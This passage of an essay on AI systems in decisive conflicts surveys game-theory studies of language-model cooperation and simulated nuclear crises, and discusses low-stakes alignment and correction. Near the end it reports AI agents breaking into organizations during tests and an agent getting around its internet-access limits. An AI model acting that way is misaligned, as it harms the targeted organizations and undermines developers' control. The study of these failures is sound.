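People drive every day, so testers have a record from which to estimate p, and other drivers are seldom trying to defeat the car. Nobody has such a record for wars between advanced AI systems. If fanatics were ten times as common as the tester in the example assumed, the real rate of disaster would be ten times the estimate, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. If the simulator omits a kind of opponent that the system will meet, q is zero for that kind, and no weight can correct for the omission.

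A system can still learn what to do in a war without knowing how likely wars are. How opponents behave matters more for this than how often wars occur. Developers could simulate many kinds of opponent and hope the real one falls within that range, but an opponent that knew about this training would have a reason to act differently from the simulated ones.

The simulator must also reward the right outcome. In the earlier dispute over territory, State A is better off with a peaceful split, although it would win a war with probability 0.6. If a simulator gives 1 point for winning a war and 0 for anything else, fighting scores 0.6 on average and settling scores 0, so training on a million simulated disputes will teach the system to fight.

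Ruin is especially hard to score because a system that loses everything in a simulation starts again. Suppose holding firm gains 10 points 19 times in 20 and leads to war the other time, which the simulator scores as −100. Holding firm is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points on average, so training favors it. But if a real war would destroy a system that could otherwise have earned another 1,000 points, holding firm is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 points.

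*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are forcibly stopped once their resources run out. This threat changes how much risk it is rational for them to take. The people they act for may not face the same threat, so an agent can become more cautious or more reckless than those people would want. Training in a simulator that gets the consequences of defeat wrong could likewise make a system too cautious or too reckless.

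### How language models act in unfamiliar conflicts

Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and then get further training on tasks such as coding. Wars between AI systems are probably a very small part of this training, if they appear at all. The models' behavior in simulated conflicts is therefore some evidence of what carries over from ordinary tasks.

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including models from the GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 generation. They had GPT-5.1 turn risks from a public list into 1,535 two-player games, each with a realistic story. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy them quickly. Each model played both sides of a game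 once, without communication. The table shows how often some of the models made the choices that gave the two sides the highest total payoff.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Across all the games, the models reached the highest combined payoff in 61 percent of cases. This figure measures how well the two sides did together, not whether each model acted rationally. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so Grok's 2 percent in that game may be rational. Chicken is more like the danger of war, since a clash is the worst outcome for both sides. Most models did better in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Cobben and colleagues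 suggest that the catastrophic payoffs deterred them. If so, the models had learned elsewhere to take account of very large losses.

However, their choices depended heavily on presentation. When the researchers removed the stories from the Prisoner's Dilemmas and gave only the payoffs, the models defected about 91 percent of the time. This need not be inconsistent, because a story about weapons may add considerations that affect a model's choice, such as lives. But it makes behavior in one version a poor guide to behavior in another. In games where two players must pick the same option, success fell by 10.5 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the options. Many models had apparently been choosing the first option, which works only if both players see the options in the same order.

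Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, although Cobben and colleagues found signs of this in only 0.34 percent of the reasoning they sampled from ten models.

The researchers then changed the prompts to give six of the models aids to cooperation. A trusted mediator who advised both players raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points. But in Chicken, messages raised the rate of crashes from 6 to 26 percent, and contracts raised it to 38 percent. Models that read that the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Driving straight is the right response to a player who will swerve, but the players crash if both reason that way.

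A model may also bring the wrong habit to a new problem. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines groups of models that could help one another by sharing information at no loss to themselves. Some models held information back and bargained over it as if in a market. The researchers read 8,807 private thoughts from 45 runs and concluded that the weaker models' failures came from deliberate strategy, not from misunderstanding the task. This resembles an agent that is used to haggling and treats every conflict as more haggling. However, the thoughts a model writes may not determine its choices.

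### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Older language models were often very cooperative. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person. Developers have since trained "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and some researchers suspected that this makes them more selfish.

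Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. Each played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times:

| Direct model | Times it cooperated | Reasoning model | Times it cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
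| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, though only slightly for Claude and DeepSeek. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o play a game about contributing to a group project, and its cooperation rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent when it took 15 reasoning steps. When groups of four played such a game for ten rounds, groups of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of o1.

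*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) used a similar game in which models could also pay to reward or punish one another. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round. Each contributed token became 1.6 tokens, shared equally, so a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token if all seven copies were in the same group. On average, GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens and Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7, but the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. However, o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest, so more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation.

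Later results also suggest that reasoning is only part of the explanation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four kinds of one-shot dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected, and Gemini did so whether its reasoning was on or off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

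In these games, maximizing points requires defecting, so the newer models acted rationally in a one-shot conflict, at least by the goal the prompt gave them. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which choice was better in every case and then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable," which helps in poker but loses points when one choice is always better.

The harmony game, which has no dilemma, is a clearer test of rationality. Cooperating gives a player more points whatever the other player does. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in this game only about 60 percent of the time, often because they tried to match a hostile partner. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated. This supports the reply that general ability carries over,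 since a plain error disappeared as models became more capable. But the newer models differ in training and size as well as in reasoning, and the harmony game has an easy answer that doesn't require predicting an opponent, which a war rarely would.

### When selection among models helps

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that scored best. They ran 1,000 steps of selection under different rules. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

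| Rules | Average payoff before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Trusted mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Enforceable contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under the last three sets of rules, selection left models that cooperated nearly all the time, because cooperation increased their own scores. In one-shot games, selection removed the little cooperation there was. A decisive conflict doesn't repeat, so the parties would need a mediator they both trust or an enforceable contract, but the conflict may be about who has the power to enforce anything.

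### Games that are about to end

The last round of a repeated game is one-shot, because neither player can respond to it afterwards. de Melo and colleagues had models play 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with computer-controlled partners. Averaged over all rounds and partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 54 percent and Gemini 3 52 percent. But in the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. GPT-5.2 got more points by defecting. Nobody could have told from the averages alone which model to trust in the last round.

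In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) added natural selection to such games. Each tournament started with 24 players, two of each of 12 kinds. Ten kinds followed fixed rules, and two were language models. Each tournament had five phases, and players that scored well left more copies in the next phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros prompted the models to maximize their total score and told them the probability that a game would end after each round.

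As in Peysakhovich and Rand's long and short games, cooperating earns more points than defecting only if the game is likely enough to continue. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets nothing. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, you average about 30 points by cooperating and 14 by defecting if the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. If that chance is 75 percent, you average about 4 points by cooperating and 5.3 by defecting.

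When the game had a 10 percent chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini 88 percent. The number of GPT-4o mini players rose from two to three, while Gemini stayed at two. When the chance was 75 percent, Gemini cooperated only 2 percent of the time and grew to 16 players, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 percent of the time and died out by the third phase.

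Anyone who chose between the two models by their results in the long games would have picked the one that failed in the short ones. This fits P3's prediction of how selection can go wrong, but a one-player lead in a tournament run once is weak evidence of which model was better. Gemini's success is also evidence for the opposite view, because the model adjusted to near one-shot games without practice rounds, apparently by reasoning about the stated odds. Its training text may have helped, since people have written more about the Prisoner's Dilemma than about almost any other game.

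### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more violent than the player had chosen.

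Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's lesser attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

This refusal looks like a more extreme form of the rule "never take less than half". Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. But the games always produced a winner, and a player that cares only about winning may have no reason to concede. The models might also have been acting as they thought the leader in the story would.

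Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different stories, which may also have contributed.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19. Gemini had predicted a large conventional attack because it had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened. In another game, Claude was far ahead one turn before the deadline. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness and lost to a nuclear threat. Gemini and Claude had both learned from many turns in which GPT-5.2 still had time to recover, and those turns did not show what it would do when it was about to lose for good.

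None of these crises was decisive for the models themselves, because a model that lost could start the next game unaffected and its decisions had no military consequences outside the game. The games show that a model's behavior can change sharply as the end approaches, but not how it would act if it could really lose all its power.

### Failures that leave time for correction

In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about a system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Suppose a translation system handles a million sentences a day, and a change in the language makes it mistranslate an extra 5 percent of them. Even if its developers didn't foresee the change, retraining the system after two days limits the extra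 mistakes to 100,000, or about 0.03 percent of the year's sentences.

In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do damage that nobody can correct afterwards. A decisive conflict is an extreme case. For such situations, Christiano has suggested adversarial training, in which one team searches for circumstances that would make the system fail and developers train it on them. This replaces some of the missing experience with foresight, but only for circumstances the team can imagine and simulate.

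Real but survivable failures can supply some experience too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during faulty tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

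Developers who respond this way can select against dangerous behavior long before a decisive conflict. The incidents also revealed behavior that the companies had not learned to prevent from simulations. If the traits behind that behavior would also be dangerous in a war, removing them now helps, through the correlated response described earlier. But developers can correct only the behavior they notice, and a change that prevents one kind of break-in may have no effect on how a system bargains.

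One correction also does not guarantee that no more will be needed. In September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company then announced a wider pause in training, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI could do this because it still controlled its systems, but after a decisive conflict, the developers might be unable to pause or retrain the winner.
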